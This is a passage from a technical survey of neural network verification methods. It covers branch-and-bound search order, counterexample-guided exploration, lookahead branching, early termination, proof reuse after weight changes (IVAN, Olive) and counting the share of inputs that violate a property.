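Breadth-first search takes the regions in the order in which it created them. Depth-first search stays inside the region it has just split until it has closed all of it, here starting on the left. Worst-bound-first search, which DeepGO and Bunel and colleagues use, takes the region with the lowest bound. If the run stops after seven checks, they leave different results:

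| Order | Global lower bound L | Certified share | Open regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first | −2 | 25% | 3 |
| Depth-first | −3 | 50% | 1 |
| Worst-bound-first | −1 | 12.5% | 3 |

Worst-bound-first search gives the best L, since only splitting the worst region can raise it. Depth-first search certifies the most here, but only because it starts on the left half, which happens to be easy. If it had started on the right, it would have certified 25%. Depth-first search also needs little memory, because at most one region per level is waiting, while breadth-first search's list can double with every level.

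Suppose the query is unsafe and the verifier finds a counterexample as soon as it checks [0.5, 0.625]. Worst-bound-first search checks this region sixth, while depth-first and breadth-first search each check it tenth. But a low bound only suggests that a region may contain a counterexample. If the counterexample were in [0.25, 0.375] instead, depth-first search would find it on the sixth check, breadth-first search on the eighth, and worst-bound-first search on the fourteenth.

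### Scoring regions by the chance of a counterexample

In 2021, Xingwu Guo and co-authors proposed eager falsification, which chooses the order in which to check the possible wrong labels. A robustness query for a digit classifier consists of nine smaller queries, one for each wrong label. According to Zhang and colleagues, the method measures how similar the labels are and starts with those most similar to the correct one. For an image of a four, it might first check whether the network can mistake the image for a nine. If the network is robust, the verifier still has to prove all nine queries.

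Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, rank the subproblems of ReLU splitting instead. They call their score counterexample potentiality. For an open subproblem with lower bound b, it is

λ·(depth/K) + (1 − λ)·(b/b_min),

where depth is the number of splits so far, K is the number of ReLUs in the network, and b_min is the lowest bound, which keeps the second term between 0 and 1. The weight λ is 0.5 by default. A closed subproblem scores −∞, and one with a confirmed counterexample scores +∞.

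The depth term favours deeper subproblems because each split removes some relaxation error, so a negative bound deep in the tree is less likely to be a false alarm. The other term favours subproblems whose enclosure reaches furthest into the unsafe outputs.

In practice the second term mostly determines the ranking. On a network with 6,244 ReLUs, depth adds only 0.0016 to the score of a subproblem 20 splits deep, while the bound can add up to 0.5. The ranking is therefore close to worst-bound-first, and exactly worst-bound-first when λ = 0.

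### ABONN and Oliva

Fukuda and colleagues' tool, ABONN, uses this score in a Monte Carlo tree search, the method DeepGame used to look for pixel changes. Each round starts at the root of the tree and moves down until it reaches a subproblem that has no children yet. At every split on the way, it takes the child with the larger value of

R + c·√(2·ln N / n).

R is the best score found below that child, n is the number of subproblems in the child's subtree, and N is the number in the parent's. The constant c is 0.2. The second term is larger for branches the search has explored less, in case their scores are misleading.

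For example, suppose the first child has a score of 0.5 and 91 subproblems, and the second has a score of 0.4 and only 9. With N = 101, their values are 0.56 and 0.60, so ABONN chooses the second child despite its lower score. If the counts were 81 and 19, the values would be 0.57 and 0.54, and ABONN would choose the first.

Zhang and colleagues' tool, Oliva, has two variants. The greedy one always splits the open subproblem with the highest score. They illustrate it with a network that has two inputs and an output that should never fall below −2.5. The first check gives a bound of −2.1, which is inconclusive, and the two cases of the first split give −2 and −1.8. Breadth-first search splits both and gets bounds of 0.4, 0.4, −0.3 and −1.4. The candidate input for the −1.4 case is a real counterexample, so the search ends after seven checks. Oliva splits the −2 case first and finds the same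 counterexample after five checks.

The second variant borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many bad moves early and fewer later. A "temperature" T starts at 1 and falls by 1% each round. At a split whose two branches differ in score by d, the variant picks a branch at random with probability e^(−d/T) and otherwise takes the better one. If d = 0.1, it takes the worse branch 45% of the time at the start, 38% after 100 rounds and 6.5% after 300. Each round adds two subproblems, so a run that needs only 200 subproblems ends after about 100 rounds, while the choice is still largely random.

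None of these methods affects soundness, because they change only the order of the checks. (A related tool, Olive, uses the same score to verify a network after its weights have changed.)

### The speedups on safe and unsafe queries

Zhang and colleagues tested Oliva on 690 robustness queries for five networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query. They chose the radius ε for each image so that the breadth-first baseline needed at least one split. The baseline used the same bounds and rule for choosing neurons as Oliva.

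| Network | Queries | Solved, breadth-first | Solved, Oliva greedy | Solved, Oliva annealing | Median speedup, greedy | Largest speedup, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 layers | 100 | 96 | 95 | 99 | 1.04 | 22.0 |
| Digits, 4 layers | 78 | 65 | 67 | 53 | 1.10 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10, base | 173 | 42 | 154 | 159 | 6.93 | 81.0 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 143 | 33 | 92 | 87 | 2.80 | 54.2 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 196 | 40 | 131 | 112 | 2.95 | 68.4 |
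| All | 690 | 276 | 539 | 510 | 2.21 | 81.0 |

The abstract reports speedups of up to 25 times on digits (from the annealing variant) and 80 times on CIFAR-10. The median speedup was 2.2 times overall and barely above 1 on digits. In the worst case, greedy Oliva took about 50 times as long as the baseline. The largest speedups come from queries on which the baseline timed out, so the true speedups there could be higher.

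The gain comes almost entirely from unsafe queries. On safe queries, Zhang and colleagues found that Oliva took about as long as breadth-first search, as expected from the argument about the 15 checks. On unsafe queries for the base and deep CIFAR-10 networks, the median speedup was roughly 2.5 to 3 times, counting only queries that both methods solved. Greedy Oliva solved 262 more CIFAR-10 queries than the baseline, and most of these were presumably unsafe.

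ABONN's results follow the same pattern. It solved 149 of 216 digit queries, slightly fewer than the 154 solved by breadth-first search, but it solved 248 of 336 CIFAR-10 queries, while breadth-first search solved 76. It was also faster on safe queries for the deep CIFAR-10 network, which surprised Fukuda and colleagues. They suspect that the new order led the neuron-selection rule to better splits. If so, the splits depended on more than the subproblem itself, and the simple argument doesn't apply.

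Most of the improvement over the baseline comes from no longer searching breadth-first, rather than from the score. Zhang and colleagues varied λ on 25 queries for the wide network and found average speedups between 3.39 and 4.69, with the best at λ = 0.5. Setting λ = 0 gives worst-bound-first search, which was therefore at least 3.39 times as fast as breadth-first search on average. A verifier that already uses worst-bound-first search has much less to gain.

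Randomness may help on hard queries. On 34 unsafe queries, the annealing variant found several counterexamples that ABONN missed, mostly on queries that took more than 300 seconds. But the annealing variant had five attempts per query with different random seeds, so the comparison favours it unless the user can run the attempts in parallel. In single runs, the greedy variant solved 40 queries that the annealing variant didn't, and the annealing variant solved 11 that the greedy one didn't.

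Oliva also solved 539 queries, compared with 307 for α,β-CROWN. The test machine had eight processor cores and, judging by the listed hardware, no graphics processor, which α,β-CROWN normally relies on. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports the opposite ranking. Of 500 queries for the same kinds of network, Oliva proved 284 safe and found 44 counterexamples, while α,β-CROWN proved 364 safe and found 7. So which tool solves more depends heavily on how many of the queries are unsafe.

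How much a better search order helps also depends on whether a quick attack has already found the easy counterexamples. In tests reported in *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification* (Davis and Wu, 2026), α,β-CROWN found 307 counterexamples on four image benchmarks, all with a gradient-based attack that runs before branch and bound. A better search order can help only with counterexamples that the attack misses, and Oliva's lead of 44 to 7 suggests that some queries have them.

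### Skipping checks along a path

To prove safe queries faster, a verifier needs fewer or faster checks. BMiner, the tool from *Mining Verdict Boundaries*, skips many of the inconclusive ones. Along any path down the tree, the bound usually rises with each split until it becomes positive, at a point called the path's verdict boundary. Ordinary branch and bound checks every subproblem up to that point, although only the last check proves anything.

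Suppose a path closes after 20 splits. Checking after every split takes 21 checks, including the one at the start. BMiner's exponential variant checks after 0, 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 splits. The bound is negative at 16 and positive at 32, so it runs a binary search between them (24, 20, 18, 19) and finds the boundary after 11 checks in total. Stopping at 32 would also close the path, but each split leaves its other case open, so there would be 32 open cases instead of 20.

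The gradient variant extrapolates from the bound's average rise per split. If the bound was −2 at the root and is −1.2 after four splits, it has risen by 0.2 per split and should reach zero after ten splits in total. BMiner checks the bound there and corrects its estimate. On one query, for paths of 16 to 40 splits, the gradient variant needed an average of 6.1 checks and the exponential variant needed 11.0. For paths of up to seven splits, the exponential variant needed fewer checks, 3.7 compared with 6.1.

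Both variants work best if the bound never falls along a path. With α,β-CROWN's bounds, this was true of 97% to 99% of paths on four networks but only 72% on the four-layer digit network. A falling bound can misdirect the search and slow it down, but BMiner still closes a subproblem only when its bound is positive.

On the 500 queries, the gradient variant reduced the average time by 17% to 30% compared with α,β-CROWN, depending on the network. It was up to 16.7% slower on individual queries, when it overshot the boundary and had to go back. The exponential variant saved only about 4%. The gradient variant proved 373 queries safe, nine more than α,β-CROWN. These tests ran on eight-core machines, and support for graphics processors is future work. The savings may be smaller on a graphics processor because it can already check many subproblems at once.

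If a verifier skips checks and then times out, L may be looser than after ordinary branch and bound. The verifier hasn't computed bounds for the subproblems it skipped, so the open subproblems below them inherit a bound from higher up the tree.

### Trying a split before making it

A verifier can also reduce the number of checks by choosing better neurons to split. Most rules estimate the effect of a split from bounds the verifier already has. Filtered smart branching, the default rule in α,β-CROWN, shortlists neurons this way and then tries a split on each. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends this to two levels. For each candidate, the method splits the neuron, splits another neuron in each of the two resulting cases, and computes the bounds. It then undoes these trial splits and makes the split that worked best. Because this takes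 a lot of computation, the method is used only near the top of the tree, where a poor split affects the most subproblems.

Marabou scores a split by the number of other neurons whose state it settles. If it settles a neurons in one case and b in the other, the score is a·b/(a + b + 1). For the same total, this gives balanced splits higher scores. A split that settles nine neurons in one case and one in the other scores 0.8, while one that settles five in each scores 2.3.

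The trial splits can also produce lemmas, facts that hold throughout the search. Suppose the input to neuron 5 lies between −0.5 and 3, so the neuron may be active or inactive. A trial split on neuron 1 narrows that range to 0.2–3 if neuron 1 is active, and to 0.1–2 if it is inactive. One of the two cases must apply, so the input to neuron 5 is always at least 0.1. So neuron 5 is always active, and the verifier never has to split it.

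Davis and colleagues report that lookahead solves up to 57% more queries. This figure comes from one benchmark, where the number solved rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. Over all the Marabou benchmarks, the increase was 2% to 3%, from 1,192 to 1,228 with one underlying splitting rule and from 1,174 to 1,201 with another. The 57% gain was also sensitive to the depth setting, and the tool solved 36 queries on that benchmark when the depth was four or six instead of five.

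In α,β-CROWN, lookahead mainly improved speed. The verifier solved 619 of 1,072 queries with lookahead and 617 without it, but lookahead made the safe queries that needed branch and bound 15% to 24% faster on average. It doesn't help with easy queries. In Marabou, it increased the solving time for one easy query from 0.22 to 2.48 seconds, almost all of it spent on trial splits, while reducing the time for a hard query from 538 to 66 seconds.

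Davis and colleagues used the lemmas only in Marabou. They considered the lemmas unsound in α,β-CROWN because its bounds can become looser after a split. But a looser bound is still valid, and so is a lemma that follows from it. Davis and Wu use such lemmas in α,β-CROWN, with a proof that requires only valid bounds.

Their method uses the trial splits mainly to find lemmas. Before the search, it fixes each undecided neuron first as active and then as inactive, and records which other neurons this settles. For example, it might find that if neuron 1 is active, neuron 5 is inactive. As in the method of Elsaleh and colleagues, a SAT solver uses these facts to close branches. The implications also shorten cuts. If the search has shown that neurons 1 and 8 cannot both be active while neuron 5 is inactive, the condition on neuron 5 is redundant because it already follows from neuron 1 being active.

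The table compares Marabou with and without the method, under a 20-minute limit per query. Both versions learn conflicts from closed branches. SafeNLP consists of queries about text classifiers.

| Benchmark | Proved safe, without | Proved safe, with | Counterexamples, without | Counterexamples, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 99 | 124 | 24 | 24 |
| Handwritten digits | 102 | 137 | 27 | 29 |
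| SafeNLP | 242 | 266 | 596 | 575 |

The method proved up to 34% more queries safe, but on SafeNLP it found 21 fewer counterexamples, so it solved only three more queries there in total. Davis and Wu explain that the lemmas change the order of subproblems, and by chance the verifier reached some counterexamples too late. In α,β-CROWN, the method proved one to four more queries safe on each of four benchmarks, and it lost no counterexamples because the attack had already found them.

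### Stopping a run that will not finish

Even with better splits and a better order, many runs will time out, and these runs take up much of the total time. On one benchmark in Kaulen, König and Hoos (2025), *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification*, α,β-CROWN ran for about 52 hours on a graphics processor and solved 193 of 500 queries. If the other 307 all ran for the full time limit, they took at least 61% of that time, because no solved query can have run longer than the limit.

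Kaulen and colleagues try to recognise such runs early. Their method pauses the verifier at regular checkpoints, and a classifier predicts whether the run will finish in the time that remains. Some of its inputs are fixed at the start:

- the gap between the two highest class scores on the original image
- the bounds from the first round of bound propagation
- the smallest margin that an attack could find
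- the number of neurons that can change state

The others change during the run and include the number of subproblems so far, the fraction already closed, and the current lower and upper bounds on the margin.

Each checkpoint has its own classifier, because the same lower bound may be promising after ten seconds and hopeless after five minutes. Kaulen and colleagues train the classifiers by running the verifier on example queries for the same network, up to the full time limit. These runs take time, so the method makes sense only for someone with many more queries about that network, such as a developer measuring the share of test images on which the network is provably robust.

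The method stops a run only when the predicted probability of a timeout exceeds a threshold θ. With θ = 0.5, it stops once a timeout is predicted to be more likely than not, while θ = 0.99 requires the prediction to be almost certain. Across several benchmarks and three verifiers, the method cut total running time by 64% on average while solving a comparable number of queries.

A wrong prediction can't produce a false proof. If the classifier predicts that a run will finish and it doesn't, the run uses up its time limit, as it would have without the classifier. If the classifier stops a run that would have finished, the user gets "unknown" instead of a verdict. When a developer is counting provably robust images, each such mistake on a robust image lowers the count by one. The count is still a valid lower bound, but it may make the network look less robust than full runs would. A mistake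 on an unsafe query can be more serious, because the user may never learn about the counterexample.

When the classifier stops a run, the published algorithm returns only "unknown". It does not report the current bounds on the margin or the fraction of closed subproblems, although the classifier receives both at every checkpoint.

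## Verifying a changed network from the old proof (2021 onward)

Developers often change a network after verifying it. Quantization rounds the weights to fewer bits so that the network runs faster, and pruning sets some of them to zero. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, and repair adjusts the weights to correct known errors. Any of these changes invalidates the old bounds, but the old splits can still be useful because similar networks tend to be hard to verify in the same places.

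### What survives a change of weights

Consider again the margin m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) + 0.3 on [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic proved it positive with seven checks and ended with four closed regions. Suppose a developer changes the weight 2 to 2.1. The four regions still cover the interval, so the verifier can keep them, but it has to recompute their bounds:

| Region | Old bound | New bound |
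|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.3 | 0.25 |
| [0.5, 0.75] | 0.3 | 0.225 |
| [0.75, 1] | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The last region is open again. Halving it gives bounds of about 0.21 and 0.075, which completes the proof after six checks. A run from scratch needs nine checks, because it first computes inconclusive bounds for [−1, 1], [0, 1] and [0.5, 1].

If the new weight were 2.4, the margin at x = 1 would be −0.1 and the property would be false. A verifier that reused the old bound of 0.05 on [0.75, 1] would miss this counterexample.

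Reuse also affects what the user has if the run stops early. After three checks from left to right, the run that reuses the regions has certified 87.5% of the interval, while the run from scratch has certified 50%. But the run from scratch already has a global lower bound of −0.8, and the run that reuses the regions has none until it has checked every inherited region once.

### Networks that change while in use

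Some networks keep learning after deployment. For example, a network that predicts how a person will move can adapt to that person. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, require the verifier to check every new version before anything else uses that version's output. This leaves little time for each check, but each version differs only slightly from the last.

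Their simplest method, branch management, keeps the old regions and recomputes the bounds, as in the example. If the certified share drops too far, the verifier divides the input set again.

A second method replaces each weight with an interval and computes bounds that hold for every network in that range. If the second weight in the example can be anywhere from 1.9 to 2.1, the worst case is 2.1 because ReLU(x) is never negative, so the proof above covers the whole range. If the weight moves to 2.05, the verifier doesn't need to compute anything. If the weight leaves the range, the verifier has to build a new interval network around the current weights. A wider range covers more weight changes but loosens the bounds, and a range that included 2.3 could never be verified because the margin at x = 1 would reach zero.

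When fine-tuning changes only the last layer, the verifier can reuse the enclosure of that layer's inputs, which it has stored for each region, and recompute only the last layer.

Wei and Liu tested these methods on a motion-prediction network with nine inputs and 100 neurons per hidden layer, using 250 regions. The predicted speeds and accelerations had to stay within fixed limits over 100 successive updates. Wei and Liu estimated the certified share of inputs by sampling random inputs and counting how many fell in a proved region.

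| Layers updated | Method | Average time | Certified share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | From scratch | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| All | Old regions | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
| All | Old regions and interval weights | 0.43 s | 93.14% |
| Last only | From scratch | 11.40 s | 94.38% |
| Last only | Old regions, recomputing the last layer | 0.47 s | 93.69% |
| Last only | All three methods | 0.12 s | 93.67% |

The fastest combinations were 27 and 94 times as fast as a run from scratch, and the certified share fell by less than one percentage point. The updates were tiny, however. When all layers changed, no layer changed by more than about 0.0005 per step, and the intervals allowed for five times that. Building a new interval network can also be slow, so the method builds it on another processor while the old one is still in use. On an image classifier, reusing the old regions cut the average time from 74.8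 seconds to 24.3, and adding interval weights cut it to 7.8.

None of the runs in the table proved the whole property, but their partial results were still useful. When the procedure reaches its computation limit, it returns "unknown" and its current regions, because the next step needs them. The verifiers described earlier discard these regions.

The same approach works when the network stays fixed and the input set moves, as with a video stream. A region that has stayed the same or shrunk keeps its old result. If the margin is at least b over a region and has Lipschitz constant K, the region also remains safe as long as every new input lies within b/K of an old one. These two rules reduced the average time on the motion-prediction task from 11.2 to 1.4 seconds without lowering the certified share.

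### IVAN and the specification tree

The methods for online verification may leave part of the input set undecided. IVAN, a 2023 tool by Ugare and colleagues, makes reuse possible in complete verifiers. It records the first run as a specification tree, in which each node is a subproblem and each edge gives the state of one neuron, such as "neuron 3 is active". The leaves are the subproblems that the verifier didn't split further. Because the edges contain no weights, the tree can be used for any network with the same architecture.

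In the paper's example, the network has two inputs between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs, r₁ to r₄, and its output must never fall below −14. The first bound on the margin is −7. The verifier proves the property after four splits, which produce a tree of nine nodes, five of them leaves. When the weights change slightly, a run from scratch rebuilds the same tree and computes nine bounds.

IVAN can avoid some of this work by starting at the five leaves, which is called reuse. In the example, all five pass, so five bound computations are enough.

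Another option, called reordering, starts from scratch but prefers splits that worked well on the old network. IVAN measures a split of neuron r at node n by how much it raised the bound in the case where it helped less:

I(n, r) = min(LB(left child) − LB(n), LB(right child) − LB(n)).

LB is the lower bound from the old run. If a split raises the bound from −7 to −2 in one case but only to −6.9 in the other, its score is 0.1, because the second case is still almost as hard as before. The average of these scores over all nodes that split r is H_obs(r). IVAN combines it with the verifier's usual score H for choosing a neuron:

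H_new(n, r) = α·H(n, r) + (1 − α)·(H_obs(r) − θ).

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the usual rule still counts. The threshold θ separates good splits from bad ones. In the example, the new ranking puts r₄ first and r₁ last, and the proof takes two splits and five bound computations.

Reusing the old tree conflicts with reordering the splits, because the old tree contains the splits that reordering is meant to avoid. IVAN therefore prunes the tree first. In the example, the split on r₁ at the root was ineffective, so IVAN removes it and gives the root the splits of the child whose bound was closer to the root's, since that child's subproblem is more like the root's. It discards everything below the other child. Three leaves remain, and all of them pass.

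The number of bound computations follows from the size of the trees. Let S be the number of nodes in the starting tree and F the number in the final one. A tree in which every split has two branches has (S + 1)/2 leaves. IVAN checks each of these, plus the F − S nodes that it adds later. If every bound takes the same time t, the total is

t·(F + (1 − S)/2).

The full theorem adds the time for choosing each new split, which is usually much shorter.

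| Method | Starting nodes S | Final nodes F | Bound computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| Reuse | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Reordering | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Pruned tree (IVAN) | 5 | 5 | 3 |

If both networks need the same tree, reuse alone can save at most slightly less than half the checks, because slightly more than half the nodes are leaves. Any larger saving has to come from a smaller tree.

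Pruning and reordering do not weaken the guarantee. Every remaining split still has both its cases, so the leaves together cover the whole query. IVAN marks a leaf safe only after computing a new bound for it and splits any inconclusive leaf further, so it is sound and complete whenever the verifier it builds on is. This argument works for any tree on the same neurons, so even a run that timed out can supply the starting tree.

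### How far the weights can move

A closed region with a large margin can tolerate some change in the weights. Ugare and colleagues calculate how much, for updates that affect only the last layer. Let δ be the size of the update, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. A tree T gives the same result on both networks, either proving the property on both or failing on both, if

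δ ≤ |LB| / (‖C‖·η).

LB is the lowest bound over the leaves of T on the old network. C contains the coefficients that turn the outputs into the margin, and ‖C‖ is their Euclidean length. η is the greatest length that the last layer's input vector can have in the enclosure.

The formula holds because an update of size δ moves the output by at most δ·η, and so the margin by at most ‖C‖·δ·η. If this limit on the change in the margin is smaller than the distance from LB to zero, the bound can't change sign.

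In the interval example, LB is 0.05 and ‖C‖ is 1. The two neurons can reach 2 and 1 together, so η = √5 ≈ 2.24, and the theorem allows an update of up to 0.022. This limit is conservative because the second weight could rise by almost 0.05 before the last region reopened. The change from 2 to 2.1 exceeds both limits, and the tree grew.

A fresh run builds exactly the same tree only if the condition also holds for every smaller tree along the way. Otherwise the new network might pass a check that the old one failed, and the run would stop splitting sooner. The theorem doesn't cover ordinary quantization, which changes every layer, so whether the trees stay similar in that case has to be tested by experiment.

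### Measured speedups

Ugare and colleagues rounded the weights of five image classifiers to 16-bit and 8-bit integers and verified local robustness. The networks had between 512 and 9,508 neurons. The baseline used ReLU splitting and solved a linear program for each subproblem. The table gives the baseline's total time divided by each method's total time, counting only queries the baseline solved.

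| Network | Rounding | Reuse | Reordering | IVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 16-bit | 2.51 | 2.71 | 4.43 |
| Digits, fully connected | 8-bit | 1.07 | 1.64 | 2.02 |
| Digits, convolutional | 16-bit | 1.62 | 2.15 | 3.09 |
| Digits, convolutional | 8-bit | 1.27 | 1.34 | 1.71 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 16-bit | 1.02 | 1.57 | 2.52 |
| CIFAR-10, small | 8-bit | 1.08 | 1.53 | 1.78 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 16-bit | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.87 |
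| CIFAR-10, wide | 8-bit | 0.75 | 1.62 | 1.53 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 16-bit | 1.64 | 2.29 | 3.21 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 8-bit | 1.15 | 1.13 | 1.25 |

The paper reports an overall geometric mean speedup of 2.4. The ten values for IVAN in the table have a geometric mean of 2.2, so the published figure presumably averages over queries instead. The coarser 8-bit rounding reduced the speedup on every network. Reordering did better than reuse in nine of the ten rows, and in one row reuse was slower than starting over.

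A few hard queries account for most of the saving. On the fully connected digit network with 16-bit weights, 86 of the 100 queries needed at most five nodes, and IVAN reduced their total time only from 19.1 to 18.1 seconds. On 12 harder queries, it reduced the total from 160 to 23 seconds. One of these fell from 75.5 to 1.7 seconds after pruning had reduced its tree from 345 nodes to 14 leaves. This was a 43-fold speedup, the largest in the paper. Without this query, the network's overall speedup would drop from 4.4 to about 2.7.

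Reusing the old proof let IVAN solve two queries that the baseline couldn't finish within its 100-second limit, although IVAN took 90.6 and 95.8 seconds.

IVAN also works with input splitting. On the ACAS Xu networks, its geometric mean speedup over RefineZono, a verifier that divides the input box, was 3.8. By total time, IVAN was 9.5 times as fast as RefineZono after 16-bit rounding and 3.1 times as fast after 8-bit rounding.

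Ugare and colleagues also tried Gurobi's built-in warm start, which begins a new optimisation from an earlier solution, and found little benefit. This is likely because an earlier solution provides a good candidate solution but not the better lower bounds needed to prove safety.

### Looking for counterexamples first

*Efficient Incremental Verification of Neural Networks Guided by Counterexample Potentiality* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Olive, which carries over the old tree's leaves along with their depths and bounds. Unlike IVAN, Olive ranks these leaves by how likely they are to contain a counterexample, using the depths and bounds to decide which leaf to recheck first.

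The greedy variant picks the deepest leaf, breaking ties by the lowest bound. The balanced variant uses Monte Carlo tree search, as ABONN does, in case the old tree is misleading. In one small example from the paper, the greedy variant finds a counterexample at the first leaf, while IVAN needs three checks. For a different update of the same network, the old tree points to the wrong branch, and the greedy variant needs six checks while the balanced variant needs four.

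The experiments covered 1,445 robustness queries, each with a limit of 1,000 seconds, on 15 altered networks. These were made from five originals by 8-bit rounding or by pruning between 0.1% and 12% of the weights. Both variants of Olive had a higher average speedup over ordinary branch and bound than IVAN did on 14 of the 15 networks. On most CIFAR-10 networks, IVAN was just under 2 times as fast as branch and bound, and Olive was 2.3 to 3.2 times as fast. On a digit network with 12% of its weights pruned, IVAN was 2.3 times as fast and Olive was about 35 times as fast.

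As with Oliva, nearly all of the advantage comes from unsafe queries. On safe queries, Olive and IVAN took about the same time.

Olive was faster on average, but it solved fewer of the hardest queries than IVAN. In total across the 15 networks, IVAN solved 105 queries that ordinary branch and bound could not, compared with 78 for the greedy variant of Olive and 85 for the balanced one. (Two of the 15 rows of results match each other for all three tools, so one of them may be a copying error.) The queries were also harder than usual, because Zhang and colleagues adjusted the radius ε until the old tree had many nodes, mostly 100 to 500. A developer whose queries are mostly easy, like those in IVAN's digit experiment, should expect a smaller gain.

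### Reusing parts of a proof

FANC, a 2022 tool from some of the researchers behind IVAN, transfers proofs using proof templates instead of a specification tree. A template is a set of values at an intermediate layer from which the rest of the network is already known to give the right label. If the enclosure for a new query fits inside a template at that layer, the verifier can stop. After a weight change, FANC adapts the templates to the new network. According to Ugare and colleagues, the method is limited to certain properties, such as changes to a small patch of the image, geometric changes, and changes to a few pixels. It also works only with incomplete verifiers, so a failed proof may leave the query undecided.

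Residual reasoning, which Elboher, Cohen and Katz introduced in 2022, applies to a series of networks that the verifier builds itself. The verifier first merges neurons in a large network to make a smaller one, so that a proof for the small network also holds for the large one. If the proof fails because the small network is too crude, the verifier separates some of the merged neurons and tries again. Earlier methods discarded the failed attempt, but residual reasoning keeps the parts of the search in which the small network was safe and skips the matching parts in the refined network. Old results can hold without new bounds because merging guarantees how the two networks are related, whereas quantization and fine-tuning do not.

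### When a fresh run is faster

Reuse depends on the two networks being similar. Ugare and colleagues tested this by changing every weight at random by up to 2%, 5% or 10%. The table gives IVAN's average speedup over 100 queries, and values below 1 mean a fresh run was faster.

| Network | 2% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 1.65 | 1.57 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 1.97 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
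| CIFAR-10, small | 1.29 | 1.09 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 1.42 | 1.08 | 0.96 |
| CIFAR-10, deep | 1.32 | 1.06 | 1.05 |

The slowdowns can be far larger. On two CIFAR-10 networks, Zhang and colleagues found that reuse helped when they pruned up to 3% of the weights. At 7%, IVAN and both variants of Olive were about 8 times slower than a fresh run on one network and 14 times slower on the other. At 12%, they were 33 and 50 times slower. But the digit network on which Olive was 35 times as fast had also lost 12% of its weights, so the percentage at which reuse stops helping differs between networks.

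The formula suggests how such losses arise. Suppose the old tree has 301 nodes, but a fresh run on the new network would prove the property with its first bound. Reuse still has to check all 151 leaves. A badly split old tree causes the same problem even after a small update, and pruning removes only the splits that scored poorly. A user can limit the losses by first running a few checks from scratch, or by running both methods in parallel.

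A tree of ReLU splits refers to particular neurons, so it has no meaning for a network with different layers. Input boxes refer only to the inputs, so they still apply when the architecture changes, but the new network may need quite different boxes.

The speedups also leave out the time spent on the first run. In the 43-fold case, the 1.7 seconds can't include the search that produced the original tree of 345 nodes. If the original network and each updated one would take equally long from scratch, a 2.4-fold speedup on a single update makes the two runs together only 1.4 times as fast as verifying both from scratch. With ten updates, the whole series is 2.1 times as fast. A developer who has already verified the original network spends no extra time on the first run. But someone who only needs a proof for the final, quantized network would finish sooner by verifying it directly.

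## Certifying a share of the inputs (2023 onward)

The verifiers described so far mostly check whether the input set contains any violation, and they stop at the first counterexample. Since 2023, several groups have asked instead how much of the input set is safe. A run that stops early can still give a numerical answer, such as "between 1% and 2% of inputs violate the property". Their verifiers continue after finding a counterexample, because one bad input doesn't show how common bad inputs are.

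### A bracket for the violation probability

When the inputs follow a known probability distribution, the violation probability is the chance that a random input violates the property. To bound it, the verifier computes both a lower and an upper bound on the margin in each region. If the lower bound is positive, the whole region is safe. If the upper bound is zero or less, every input in the region violates the property, so the region is unsafe. Otherwise, the region stays open.

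Let V be the total probability of the regions proved unsafe, and O the total probability of the open ones. Then

V ≤ violation probability ≤ V + O.

The upper end is 1 minus the certified share. The bracket can only narrow, because a region that the verifier has proved safe or unsafe never becomes open again.

Take the opening example with the constant 0.3 replaced by −0.05:

m(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − 2·ReLU(x) − 0.05, with x uniform on [−1, 1].

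The margin is zero or negative when x is below −0.95 or above 0.95, so the true violation probability is 5%. One evaluation at x = 1, where the margin is −0.05, is enough to refute the yes-or-no property, but finding the share of inputs that violate it takes longer. The table shows the results of interval arithmetic when the verifier halves each undecided region in turn.

| Equal regions that would cover [−1, 1] | Checks so far | Unsafe regions | Open regions | Bracket |
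|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 13 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 37.5% |
| 16 | 19 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 18.75% |
| 32 | 25 | 0 | 3 | 0% to 9.38% |
| 64 | 31 | 1 | 4 | 1.56% to 7.81% |
| 128 | 39 | 5 | 4 | 3.91% to 7.03% |

The lower end stays at zero for a long time, because a region counts as unsafe only if the bounds prove that every point in it is unsafe. The counterexample at x = 1 doesn't raise the lower end, since a single point has zero probability.

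### Counting every violation

Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, compute the exact share of inputs that violate a property. They argue that a yes-or-no verdict isn't enough to rank two networks that both violate the property or to predict how often a network will fail.

Their algorithm uses an ordinary complete verifier to check whether each region contains a violation and whether it contains a safe input. It marks the region safe if there is no violation and unsafe if there is no safe input. If the region contains both, the algorithm halves it and checks each half the same way. At the end it adds up the unsafe regions. In the paper's example, a small network has two inputs, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.01. Of the 10,201 possible inputs, 8,951 violate the property, a violation rate of 87.7%.

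The steps of 0.01 ensure that halving finishes, because the regions eventually shrink to single points. Marzari and colleagues write that their approach wouldn't need the steps if the verifier could handle continuous values, but halving might then never finish. In the example with −0.05, no halving point ever equals 0.95, so some region always contains both safe and unsafe inputs.

Counting violations is at least as hard as ordinary verification, because a count of zero proves the property. Marzari and colleagues show that it is #P-complete, so it is among the hardest problems of counting solutions to an NP question. They use Katz and colleagues' translation from 3-SAT, in which each satisfying assignment corresponds to one violation if every input is exactly 0 or 1.

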